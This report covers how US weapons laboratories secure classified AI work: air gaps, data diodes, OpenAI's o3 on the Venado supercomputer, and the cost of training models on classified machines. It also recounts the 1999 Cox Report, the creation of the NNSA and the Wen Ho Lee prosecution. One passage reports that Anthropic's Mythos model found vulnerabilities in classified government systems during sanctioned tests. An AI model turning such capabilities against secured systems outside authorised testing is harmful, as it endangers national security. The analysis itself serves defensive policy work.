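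The computers are in guarded areas, where anyone without a clearance must have an escort. Many are also in vault-type rooms, which have combination locks and alarms that detect movement inside or a break through the walls, floor or ceiling. Staff can leave a classified computer running overnight in such a room instead of locking its disks in a safe. They leave their phones and smartwatches outside. Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data off its accessible networks, on magnetic tapes that a robot fetches, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026. The laboratory let Vox's reporter see the tape library through a window but did not let him ask the AI questions.

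Classified computing uses its own cables, switches and desktop machines, which connect to each other but not to the internet, an arrangement called an air gap. The classified network has to run between sites because scientists at Livermore use Venado from nearly 900 miles away. Encryption devices scramble the data before it leaves one guarded area and unscramble it in the next.

An air gap stops most attackers who work over the internet, but it does less against someone who gets a person or a program inside. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 although their controllers had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB stick. A program that gets inside may also find many weaknesses. In June 2026 a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during tests with intelligence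 agencies (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official added that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The tests are not direct evidence about DOE's networks, but they are a good reason not to rely on an air gap alone.

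Portable storage is the easiest way to move data across the air gap between classified and unclassified networks. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee moved weapons files off the classified network at Los Alamos and copied them to tapes. Laboratories now block or lock USB ports, keep inventories of classified disks and tapes, and give some staff desktop computers without disks.

Some files still have to move between unclassified and classified systems. To bring one in, staff scan it for malicious software and then copy it to a new disc or send it through a data diode. This link has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. Taking a file out is harder because a trained reviewer must first confirm that it contains no secrets. A reviewer can check a ten-page report, but nobody can read through a model's billions of weights and tell whether they encode the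 dimensions of a weapon part. A model trained on classified data will therefore almost certainly have to stay on classified systems.

Before a new system handles classified data, an official must also accept its security plan and authorise it to operate, a step called accreditation. Major changes to the system can require a new review. The basic layers are decades old, though DOE's new security order of August 2026 may have changed some details.

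### Venado's move behind the fence

Los Alamos opened Venado in April 2024 for unclassified research. The computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU, and 920 chips without GPUs.

During Venado's open year, Danny Perez's team used it to train models that predict the forces between atoms in a material, such as the wall of a fusion reactor. The machine ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day, and the team could produce a new model within 24 hours instead of waiting weeks, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). The team was also working with a German institute towards a single model that could describe any material.

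In January 2025, Los Alamos announced the OpenAI agreement and the plan to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Sandia staff had had an AI chat tool for sensitive but unclassified questions since May 2024 (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025), but classified questions required a model on a classified network.

Los Alamos had always intended to move the machine. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing there, said the move came quickly because AI was advancing so fast. Vox reported that the move cut off some open research projects.

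In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos under armed guard, with the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to the classified network "earlier this year", was running o3. But Vox dates the move to August, and reports that scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. The laboratory said on 1 May that the move was under way, so it probably finished between May and August.

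If Venado was still on an open network when the briefcases arrived, OpenAI could have sent the weights electronically. Choosing armed delivery instead would suggest that the company or the laboratory already wanted to handle the weights almost like a weapons secret.

Los Alamos planned to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and how to prevent the misuse of biology, among other subjects. Scientists use the model from their desks, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

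The laboratory also has data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, the last in 1992. Vox calls this material training data for AI, but the laboratory's announcements about OpenAI describe running a finished model. Scientists can paste a classified document into a question, or let software look one up, without changing the model's weights. The question and the answer would then be classified. Further training on the test data would make the weights themselves classified. It could also weaken the Sigma system, because the model might repeat material from one category to someone approved only for another.

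### Who controls the OpenAI weights

The published terms deal more with how the laboratories use the model than with who controls its weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a deployment with Microsoft, OpenAI's computing partner. For nuclear security work, the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. The announcement does not specify who may copy the weights, whether the laboratories may train them further, or what happens to them when the partnership ends. An unpublished contract may cover these points.

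Los Alamos almost certainly has day-to-day control. The machine has no outside connection, so OpenAI can't monitor it from its own offices. OpenAI's review of use cases therefore depends on what the laboratories tell it and what its cleared staff see.

The guards and the classified network protect only the Los Alamos copy of o3's weights. OpenAI sold access to o3 to the public, so it needed copies of the same weights, or very similar ones, on commercial servers. A foreign intelligence service that wanted o3 would probably have tried those servers first. The Los Alamos copy would become the main target only if it contained something the commercial version did not, such as weapons data.

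OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but neither the company nor Los Alamos appears to have announced a newer one on Venado. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) and *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) both mention "advanced reasoning models" on the machine without naming any. The laboratories may have updated the model without announcing it. If they have not, weapons scientists are using a model from early 2025 while colleagues doing unclassified work use current ones. In July 2026 OpenAI promised about 2,000 Genesis researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding agent, and offered some laboratory leaders early access to new models. OpenAI can update those services on its own servers, but each new model for Venado has to be moved across the air gap.

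### Amazon's classified cloud

In June 2026, the NNSA announced a classified cloud that it set up with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's commercial cloud computing business (NNSA, 2026). The cloud is for Secret/Restricted Data, which is nuclear weapons information classified at the Secret level. People in DOE's system generally need a Q clearance to see this information, even though it is classified only as Secret.

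The cloud is the first to receive what the agency calls enterprise authorization to process such data, which presumably means that one approval covers the whole weapons complex and each site does not have to accredit its own version. The laboratories that design weapons and the plants that make them can use it to share engineering software, run simulations and analyse data. The NNSA will also use it for its first Genesis Mission work.

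A shared system helps engineers who now struggle to exchange designs, but it makes the separation between users more important. With wrongly set permissions, an insider at one plant might reach data from several laboratories. The NNSA says the cloud maintains boundaries between its users. The announcement does not give the location of the servers, the number of GPUs, or the division of work between Amazon's staff and the government's, details that would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to keep model weights there.

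Other companies are entering the same market. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, would run its cloud in data centres accredited for intelligence work. Such suppliers might bring new accelerators into classified use faster than a laboratory that buys a supercomputer every few years.

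### Mission and Vision

In October 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two supercomputers from HPE and Nvidia, called Mission and Vision. Both depended on future funding from Congress. Mission will run only classified work and will replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current machine for weapons simulations. Vision will be open for unclassified work and have similar AI capability.

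The first part of Mission, called Starlight, was due to arrive in late 2026, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). It consists of two standard Nvidia racks with 72 GPUs each. Los Alamos expects each GPU to deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of a Venado GPU. If so, Starlight's 144 GPUs would have about two-thirds of Venado's AI capacity. The comparison probably uses the low-precision arithmetic that suits running a model, so the gain in training would be smaller.

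In August 2025, Los Alamos expected to install a new AI machine for basic science, probably Vision, in 2026. But by July 2026, NNSA (2026) expected to deploy Mission and Vision fully in 2027 and 2028. The researchers who lost access to Venado when it moved to the classified network in 2025 may therefore wait two years or more for an open replacement.

NVIDIA describes Vision as a place where scientists can train models and test ideas before they move to "higher-consequence work". Los Alamos also plans to use the new machines for URSA, its AI agent that helps scientists propose hypotheses, plan experiments and run simulations. URSA already runs on Venado. An agent on a classified machine has to stay within the same need-to-know limits as the person it works for, which is harder when it searches many files by itself.

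### Open and classified machines for training

Suppose the government wanted to train a large AI model of its own. The table compares the two kinds of machine it could use.

| | Open machines | Classified machines |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | About 100,000 in Frontier and Aurora, with more arriving | About 44,000 in Livermore's El Capitan and 2,560 in Venado |
| Engineers | Any approved user, including many foreign nationals | People with a clearance and a need to know |
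| Data and software | Users download most of it directly | Staff scan each file and bring it across the gap |
| Repair | The manufacturer can examine logs and take parts back | Technicians need clearances or escorts, and disks that held secrets cannot leave |
| Outside collaborators | Universities, companies and foreign institutes | Mainly the other weapons laboratories and cleared company staff |
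| Publication | Normal, and expected of non-proprietary users | Only after a classification review |

The open side is also getting new machines sooner. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that Oak Ridge's Lux was running by November 2026, though DOE had planned it for early that year.

The weapons laboratories still have enough hardware to train a large model. If Venado's GPUs sustained 32 per cent of their 16-bit peak, as Frontier's did in the Oak Ridge test, the machine would perform about 8 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, it could train the mixture-of-experts model from the earlier example, which requires 3.6 × 10^24 operations, in about 50 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take nearly four years on Venado, but only about 12 weeks on El Capitan at the same efficiency. But the NNSA bought El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons, and would have to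 suspend most of that work during the run.

Finding the engineers would probably be harder. Very few people have managed a training run of that size, most of them work for companies, and many are foreign citizens who can't normally get a clearance. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that on AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". An American engineer hired for the project might also wait months for a Q clearance, but could start work on an open machine within weeks.

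Training text is fairly easy to import onto a classified network. Twenty trillion tokens take up about 80 terabytes at four bytes each, which would fit on a few dozen disks or pass through a 10-gigabit data diode in 18 hours. Small software changes are more of a nuisance, because AI engineers install new versions all the time, often to fix a fault they found that morning, and each version has to go through the import process.

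### Why running a model is easier

Running a finished model requires little hardware and few transfers into the classified system. Staff bring in the weights and the software that runs them, and may then leave both unchanged for months. GPUs like Venado's each have roughly 100 gigabytes of fast memory, so about 20 could hold the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model, with a few more for working space. Together, these GPUs would make up about 1 per cent of Venado. If one fails, the laboratory can restart that copy of the model or send questions to another copy.

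In a large training run, thousands of GPUs have to work in sync for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, Venado would have about one interruption a day and El Capitan about 20. Software can restart most such runs from a checkpoint, but some faults are obscure enough that engineers need the manufacturer's help. Engineers on an open machine can send the manufacturer the error logs the same day, but on a classified machine a reviewer has to approve the logs for release first, or a specialist with a security clearance has to travel to the site.

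People also need to make judgments during a training run. They compare small experiments, look for bad data and decide whether a sudden jump in the error rate is serious. Outside researchers can help with this on Frontier, but almost none of them could see a classified run, and the team could not publish the details of a problem to find out whether anyone else had solved it.

Los Alamos National Laboratory wants to build its own AI models as well as run those developed elsewhere. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a fact sheet from its government affairs office, proposes using experimental data, including weapons-test data, to build "frontier-class AI models". The fact sheet requests sustained investment but does not specify where the main training would take place.

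The laboratory could start from an open-weight model, or from one that a company had agreed to share, and use a classified machine only to train it further on secret data. This takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens of classified text, perhaps 15 million pages, would need about 1.8 × 10^21 operations. Venado could do that in under an hour at the speed assumed above. The full project would take much longer, because staff would have to prepare the documents, try different settings and test the results, but it would not occupy the whole machine for weeks.

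Dividing the work this way would let foreign scientists and outside engineers help with the first stage, and only the second would need cleared staff. It would also leave the starting model's checkpoints on an open supercomputer or a company's servers for months. If that model was already good at cyberattacks or weapons design, moving the final version to Los Alamos would protect the secrets added there, but a thief could still get those abilities by stealing an earlier checkpoint.

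## The 1999 Cox Report and the reorganisation that followed

In May 1999 a House committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing warhead designs from the weapons laboratories. The committee overstated much of its evidence about the thefts, but it was right that security was poor. The spy scandal led Congress to reorganise the weapons programme within five months and create the NNSA, which oversees the laboratories.

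The House had set up the nine-member committee in June 1998 to find out whether American companies had helped China improve its missiles while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired it. The committee added the laboratories to its inquiry only in October, according to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique from Stanford University. The committee delivered a classified report on 3 January 1999, leaving it at most about three months to study nuclear weapons. After a long argument with the White House over what to keep secret, it released a censored version on 25 May.

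### What the committee claimed

The claims about warheads are in the second chapter, *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, which the government's govinfo site carries. The committee made five main claims:

- China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on long-range missiles.
- The thefts began by the late 1970s and "almost certainly" continued.
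- China's main targets were Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge.
- The stolen information had saved China years of work and would help it build small, modern warheads.
- Security at the weapons laboratories did not meet "even minimal standards".

The most important of the seven warheads was the W-88, a compact, tapered weapon that the US Navy carries on its Trident submarines. China's long-range missiles then sat in fixed silos and carried large, heavy warheads. A smaller warhead would fit on missiles carried by road or submarine, which would be much harder to destroy. The committee also described two thefts of information on the neutron bomb, a weapon that produces more radiation and less blast. It dated the first, which involved the W-70 warhead, to the late 1970s and traced it to Livermore. China tested a neutron bomb in 1988.

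### The walk-in's document

The main evidence on the W-88 came from a "walk-in", a person who approaches an intelligence service uninvited. In 1995, outside China, this person gave the CIA a Chinese government document marked Secret. It contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on five other American warheads.

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Cox Report*, the academic Hui Zhang wrote in 2025 that nobody has explained why China would reveal its own success. Government analysts still concluded that the walk-in's document contained real secrets. Scientists from the weapons laboratories, who could compare it with the actual designs, helped assess it.

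The document was therefore good evidence that China had some classified information, but not of how much, since Chinese intelligence had presumably chosen what to hand over. It also did not identify the person or laboratory that had lost the information. The W-88, the five other warheads and the W-70 make up the committee's total of seven. The committee's sweeping charge about the whole missile arsenal thus seems to rest largely on this one document, unless the classified version of the report contains more.

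The committee also noted that China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests by 1996, against about 1,030 by the United States and 210 by France, and thought this too few to develop advanced warheads alone. China's last series of tests, from 1992 to 1996, had already made some American officials suspicious because it seemed to involve small, light warheads. The test record is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't show which knowledge China stole and which it found in journals or worked out for itself.

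### What investigators could trace

DOE investigators looked for people who had worked on the W-88 and had also travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. By the spring of 1995 this search had led them to a suspect at Los Alamos, Wen Ho Lee, whom the committee did not name. The next section covers his prosecution. The method was likely to find a laboratory scientist whether or not the leak came from a laboratory. As Johnston and colleagues point out, the Defense Department and its contractors also held design information on deployed weapons.

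By January 1999, neither DOE nor the FBI had begun to investigate the loss of information on the other five warheads. The FBI had a suspect in the earlier W-70 case, a Livermore employee with access to several warhead designs, but the public chapter reports no prosecution.

The clearest case against an individual was Peter Lee's. Lee was a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and for a Livermore contractor. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to giving Chinese scientists classified information during a visit in 1985. He had explained how to use lasers to compress a tiny capsule of fuel until it undergoes nuclear fusion, a technique for studying nuclear explosions in miniature. He also admitted to the FBI that in a 1997 lecture in Beijing he had described classified research on detecting submarines. The government did not prosecute him for the lecture, because the Defense Department wanted to keep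 the subject out of court. The court fined him $20,000 and ordered him to spend a year in a halfway house and do 3,000 hours of community service.

His conviction proved that China had obtained secrets from a laboratory scientist, but it was unrelated to the W-88 document. In *An Accurate Reading of the Cox Committee Report* (Bereuter, 1999), Representative Doug Bereuter, a member of the committee, nevertheless cited the guilty plea to answer a critic who doubted the neutron bomb theft.

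Some classified information was lost without the involvement of a spy. In one case, Chinese scientists pressed a visitor from an American laboratory to help with a nuclear weapons problem. He knew the answer was classified, so he offered an analogy, and saw at once that they had understood it. A background check would have done little to prevent this disclosure.

### The April damage assessment

The committee had asked for an assessment of the harm. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave the job to Robert Walpole, an intelligence officer who specialised in nuclear weapons. Walpole's team included the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and weapons designers from all three laboratories. A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the work and agreed with it.

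Tenet published the main findings in the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) on 21 April, a month before the Cox Report came out. Walpole's team agreed with the committee that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons by helping it avoid unpromising designs.

The team was much more cautious about how much China had gained from spying and what effect it had had. China had also learned from publications, conferences, press leaks, declassified American documents and its own research, and the team could not determine how much each source had contributed. It did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints. The spying had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed missiles.

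Parts of the Cox Report are almost as cautious. The committee wrote only that China "may have" acquired blueprints, and admitted that the acceleration was hard to assess "because so much is unknown". These doubts appear deep in the chapter, while the opening summary states the thefts and their effects far more confidently.

### The Stanford critique

The Stanford critique appeared in December 1999. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons. Iain Johnston wrote on Chinese politics, Marco Di Capua on scientific exchanges and Lewis Franklin on missiles. Michael May edited the critique. May had directed Livermore and Di Capua still worked there, so neither was neutral about the laboratories, but both knew the subject well.

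The table compares the committee's claims with the two main assessments.

| Cox committee's claim | Damage assessment | Stanford critique |
|---|---|---|
| China stole design information on the most advanced US warheads | China obtained classified weapons information by espionage, but the full extent is unknown | The walk-in's document is the main public evidence, and may contain only public information |
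| The thefts saved China years | They probably accelerated its work, but their share of its progress is unknown | The committee gives no proof and neglects China's other sources |
| China has design information "on a par with our own" | Significant deficiencies remain in China's programme | Extremely unlikely, given China's actual weapons |
| China will use the information in its next warheads | It will be useful for future designs | China could not rely on new designs without testing them |
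| Stolen computer codes could speed up China's work | Not in the public findings | They would help a little, but not enough to produce a new weapon |
| Laboratory security fails minimal standards | Not in the public findings | There were real lapses, but the committee never defines the standards |

Panofsky argued that China had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and promised not to test again. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on someone else's computer codes. This argument is strong for information China obtained after 1996, but weaker for the W-88, because the alleged theft took place between 1984 and 1992, according to the encyclopedia entry. China could have tried out the ideas in its tests from 1992 to 1996. Panofsky accepted that one of the weapons tested may have used similar principles,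 though he thought it was larger than the W-88 and not a copy.

The committee named three American computer codes that China had acquired. Panofsky replied that they were reactor engineering codes, openly available around the world. He thought even the secret weapons codes would be hard for an outsider to interpret, because their authors had adjusted them to fit particular designs. An AI model's weights have much less of this protection, because a thief can run the model without understanding how its developers trained it.

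The committee suggested that secrets had passed to China through meetings between American and Chinese weapons scientists. Di Capua described a small programme in the 1990s, with two people at each of the three American laboratories, in which a group of government agencies approved every topic in advance. He wrote that none of the discussions came close to helping Chinese weapons designers. The case of the visitor who gave away too much with an analogy shows that scientists could still disclose sensitive information at such meetings.

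The Stanford assessment is least convincing on security standards, because it says the committee gave no evidence of lapses when the chapter contains a good deal. The phrase about minimal standards came from DOE's new head of counterintelligence in November 1998. The department had no devices to detect intruders on its network, staff had put classified information on unclassified systems, and more than 250,000 unmonitored emails left Sandia every week. Scientists from one laboratory had met foreign colleagues at a Holiday Inn in Albuquerque to avoid the security procedures. Panofsky, who contributed to the assessment, agreed that there had been lapses and that the counterintelligence effort seemed inadequate.

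The critique also has factual errors, such as dating the damage assessment to 1998, but the Cox Report has more embarrassing ones. The committee wrote that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, pointed this out in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*. Spratt had voted for the report, as had every other committee member. According to Johnston and colleagues, Democratic leaders had decided not to turn it into an election issue.

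### The committee's replies

Nicholas Rostow wrote a reply to the Stanford critique. The Project on Defense Alternatives' *The Cox Report* lists the reply as coming from Cox's office. OC Weekly, a local paper hostile to Cox, quoted a Republican staff member as saying that the critique was its authors' personal opinion, which "might be right or wrong", and that they were "biased". These quoted remarks do not answer any of the critique's technical points.

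Bereuter had offered a better defence in July, in reply to James Gordon Prather, a conservative critic who blamed the Clinton administration's release of nuclear information and denied that there had been any espionage. Bereuter said that evidence in the public or classified report supported every finding, and that critics were misreading carefully chosen words. He also pointed out that no public library held detailed warhead designs.

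The Stanford assessment acknowledged that the missing evidence might be classified. But Walpole's team had access to highly sensitive intelligence and help from people who designed the weapons, and still could not determine the extent of the losses or their effect. Classified evidence is therefore unlikely to justify the committee's confidence.

China had acquired some classified warhead information, and at least one laboratory scientist had given it other secrets. The source of the W-88 information, the amount that China obtained and the effect on its weapons remained unknown. Later Chinese progress does not settle these questions. The Pentagon reported in 2015 that China had put multiple warheads on some of its large DF-5 missiles, but Walpole's team had concluded in 1999 that China had been technically able to do this for years.

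### The Rudman report

President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the laboratories. A four-member panel led by the board's chairman, the former Republican senator Warren Rudman, released *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* on 15 June 1999.

The panel agreed with the intelligence agencies about the spying but thought politicians and the press had exaggerated it. "Possible damage has been minted as probable disaster," it wrote (FAS, *China Spy Report Is Melodrama*, 1999). It was far harsher about the Department of Energy, which it called "a dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself.

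The panel's main complaint was that nobody was clearly responsible. DOE had inherited its work from many parts of the government in 1977, and its field offices dated back to the Atomic Energy Commission. Instructions reached a laboratory through several layers of officials, so each layer could blame another when something went wrong. Congressional auditors, DOE's own inspectors and special commissions had criticised security for two decades. According to Johnston and colleagues, the panel found that most of the resulting improvements were short-lived and that DOE had ignored many of the reviews. The panel partly blamed arrogance among scientists who resented outside supervision, though it praised the quality of their work.

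DOE counterintelligence had recently made some progress. In February 1998 Clinton had ordered DOE to put a senior FBI agent in charge of it, and Congress had doubled the programme's budget to $15.6 million for fiscal year 1999. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson complained that the Cox committee gave the laboratories too little credit for such changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Assail Contents of Report on China Spying*. Rudman's panel doubted that improvements would outlast the secretary who ordered them, and wanted Congress to change DOE's organisation by law.

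The 1999 Rudman report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, proposed that Congress either move the nuclear weapons programme into an independent agency that reported to the president or create a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, whose head would report directly to the energy secretary. Under either option, one person would control the weapons programme and be responsible for its security.

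Panofsky liked the second idea, a separate weapons agency, partly because it might protect open research. When DOE found a fault in one place, it tended to issue rules for the whole department, so laboratories with few secrets had to follow procedures meant for weapons designers. A weapons agency could have its own strict rules. But he doubted reorganisation would be enough while DOE held more than 200 million pages of classified documents. He wanted "very high fences" around the most sensitive information and fewer restrictions on the rest. He also warned that no barrier could stop a cleared employee determined to give secrets away.

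### How Congress created the NNSA

Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency and created the National Nuclear Security Administration in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, which Clinton signed on 5 October 1999. The agency opened on 1 March 2000 and took over the three weapons laboratories, the weapons factories and the navy's reactor programme.

The head of the NNSA is also an under secretary of energy. Under the act, the secretary could give orders to the agency through its head, but other DOE officials could not direct its staff or contractors. The secretary still made policy for the whole department. In principle, a DOE security office could therefore write a rule for every laboratory, while the NNSA enforced it at the weapons sites.

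Clinton disliked the arrangement but signed the act because it also paid for the armed forces. He announced that Richardson would run the new agency himself and that DOE officials would hold posts in both organisations. Members of Congress protested that this defeated the purpose of the reorganisation. The NNSA got a separate head in mid-2000, when the Senate confirmed John Gordon, an Air Force general and deputy director of the CIA. Congress later banned the double appointments.

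The reorganisation did not cover the science laboratories. Oak Ridge, which now houses the Frontier supercomputer, stayed under the Office of Science, although the Cox committee had listed it among China's four main targets.

### Later verdicts on the NNSA

In January 2007 GAO found that the NNSA had made progress in several areas but was still not fully effective at managing security. The agency had too few trained security staff at its sites, lacked steady security leadership at headquarters and did not collect enough data to compare performance across sites. The NNSA and DOE also still disagreed about how separate they should be. Congress had reduced that separation a few months earlier by moving the NNSA's counterintelligence programme back into DOE.

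A congressional commission on nuclear strategy, led by the former defence secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger, concluded in 2009 that the NNSA had not met its founders' hopes. The commission thought the agency had too little independence and recommended making it a separate body that would report to the president through the energy secretary.

The most thorough review came from a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. Congress set up the panel after three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee in 2012. The panel concluded in *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise* (2014) that the reform had failed to produce the effective organisation Congress intended.

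The panel found that the NNSA and DOE had overlapping headquarters staffs, and that officials with no responsibility for the weapons work could still delay it. Semi-autonomy had blurred responsibility, which was the problem Rudman's panel had wanted to solve. Relations with the laboratories had also deteriorated. Federal officials checked many small tasks, and the laboratories no longer felt that the government trusted their advice.

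Augustine and Mies proposed bringing the weapons programme fully back into DOE under a strong secretary and renaming the department the Department of Energy and Nuclear Security. This was the opposite of what Perry and Schlesinger had wanted. Augustine and Mies reasoned that only a cabinet member had enough influence with the president and Congress to get decisions made, and that an independent programme would lack such an advocate.

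Their diagnosis is more convincing than a simple verdict for or against autonomy. Reorganising an agency can clarify who is responsible for a lost file, but it doesn't install intrusion detectors or train security officers. The management failures they found don't prove that secrets were less safe in 2014 than in 1999, because nobody had a reliable count of the losses in either year. Congress kept the NNSA semi-autonomous and asked the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration to track the agency's attempts to improve. In 2020 the two organisations reported progress, but still wanted the agency's rules to burden the laboratories less.

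## The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee

The search for whoever had leaked the W-88 information led to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked on weapons simulation codes at Los Alamos. He spent nine months in jail, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one charge of keeping a tape of weapons data. The government never charged him with giving secrets to China. Nobody has established why he made the tapes or what happened to them.

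### How the inquiry settled on one man

The fullest public account is the Department of Justice's *The Bellows Report* (2000), an internal review led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows. His team conducted about 170 interviews and collected some 42,000 pages of documents. Censors removed many passages from the report before its release.

In the summer of 1995, DOE's intelligence office asked a group of weapons designers and analysts whether China had used stolen American secrets. By September the group had agreed on nine short points. It concluded that China had obtained a limited amount of classified information but might have made its advances on its own. The information had also circulated widely within the American weapons programme.

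The FBI never received the nine points. DOE intelligence officials briefed the bureau in October without a weapons designer present, and they described the group's conclusions inaccurately. *The Predicate*, the chapter by Bellows's team on this mistake, concludes that the FBI then "investigated the wrong crime" from May 1996 until early 1999.

DOE's search for a suspect produced a list of 32 people at Los Alamos and Livermore. The investigators then ruled out Livermore because they misunderstood which information had leaked. Their final report described Lee as the only person they had found with the opportunity, motive and legitimate access. Two days after receiving it, the FBI opened a full investigation of only Lee and his wife, Sylvia. Senator Richard Bryan later said that the W-88 information had gone to 546 offices across the government, according to the Senate Intelligence and Judiciary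 Committees' *The Wen Ho Lee Matter* (2001).

It was reasonable to suspect Lee. In 1982 he had contacted someone under investigation for espionage, and he denied it until the FBI showed that it had proof. He had also traveled to China twice and met nuclear scientists there. Bellows's team agreed in *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* that he deserved a full investigation, but not as "the only suspect".

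### Three years without a search

The FBI was investigating the wrong crime, but Lee had broken the rules. By 1994 he had copied weapons simulation codes from the classified network at Los Alamos to the open one, and from there to portable tapes.

The FBI could have discovered this years before it did. In April 1995 Lee signed forms allowing searches of his work computers, but the FBI did not learn of the forms until much later. In 1996 an FBI lawyer advised that a search would need a court order, and in 1997 Justice Department lawyers refused to request one. The report's opening chapter, *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, concludes that agents could have searched the files at any time from 1996 to 1998, and possibly as early as 1994.

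Lee also kept his access to secrets while he was the main suspect in an espionage case. DOE and FBI officials feared that removing his clearance would alert him and cause them to lose evidence, according to the Department of Justice's *Chapter Eighteen*. In August 1997 the FBI director, Louis Freeh, told DOE that the investigation was no longer a reason to let Lee keep his access. DOE did nothing for more than a year. During that time Lee could enter a vault holding 50,000 classified documents and use the weapons division's classified computers, and nobody was monitoring him. In 1997 he made another tape, which Bellows's team considered one of his most damaging.

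DOE finally restricted his access in December 1998. According to Bryan, Lee then tried to get into the weapons design area 18 times in about six weeks, once at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve. In March 1999 he agreed to a search of his office. Los Alamos fired him a few days later, and investigators later found evidence of the copying.

Lee had copied the equivalent of about 400,000 pages. The files included codes that simulate a nuclear explosion, the dimensions and materials of actual weapons, and data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests.

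### The indictment and the jail

On 10 December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts. Thirty-nine were under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. The other 20 were under the Espionage Act, which also covers taking or keeping defence information without giving it to anyone. Ten of these were for obtaining the information and ten for keeping it, according to the Congressional Record (2000).

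The counts punishable by life in prison required proof that Lee meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Attorney General Janet Reno personally approved those counts, as one of her prosecutors later told the court.

Judge James Parker refused bail at the end of December. He was concerned about seven tapes that the FBI could not find, according to StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2000). Lee swore that he had destroyed them. Lee could have moved or sold the tapes at any time in the nine months between his dismissal and his arrest, which weakens the argument that he was too dangerous to release.

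Lee was in solitary confinement except for one hour a week with his family. Bryan said he had been told that jailers kept a light on in the cell day and night and shackled Lee even when he exercised. Some limits on his visitors and calls were reasonable if the tapes still existed, but shackles did nothing to stop him from passing on a message. Bryan understood that several confessed spies, including the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, had not faced such harsh conditions before trial.

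### Why the case fell apart

Robert Messemer, the lead FBI agent, testified in December 1999 that Lee had tricked a colleague into letting him use a computer by saying he wanted to print a résumé. Judge Parker cited Lee's deceptions when he denied bail. In August 2000, Messemer admitted that Lee had told the colleague he wanted to download files. "My testimony was incorrect," he told the judge, according to the Associated Press's *FBI Agent Recants Testimony* (2000).

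Prosecutors had described the files as Secret and Confidential, but when Lee copied them they were marked "Protect as Restricted Data", which Los Alamos used for computer files that nobody had yet reviewed for classification. Officials gave them the higher markings only after the investigation began. Lee still had no right to take them, but the original marking made it harder to prove that he knew how sensitive they were.

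Experts also disagreed about their value. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, testified that the collection could help someone build anything from a crude terrorist bomb to the best American designs. Weapons experts at the August hearing said it was of little value to foreign powers (Salon, 2000). Much of the physics was public, but working codes with data on real weapons are worth more than the published equations.

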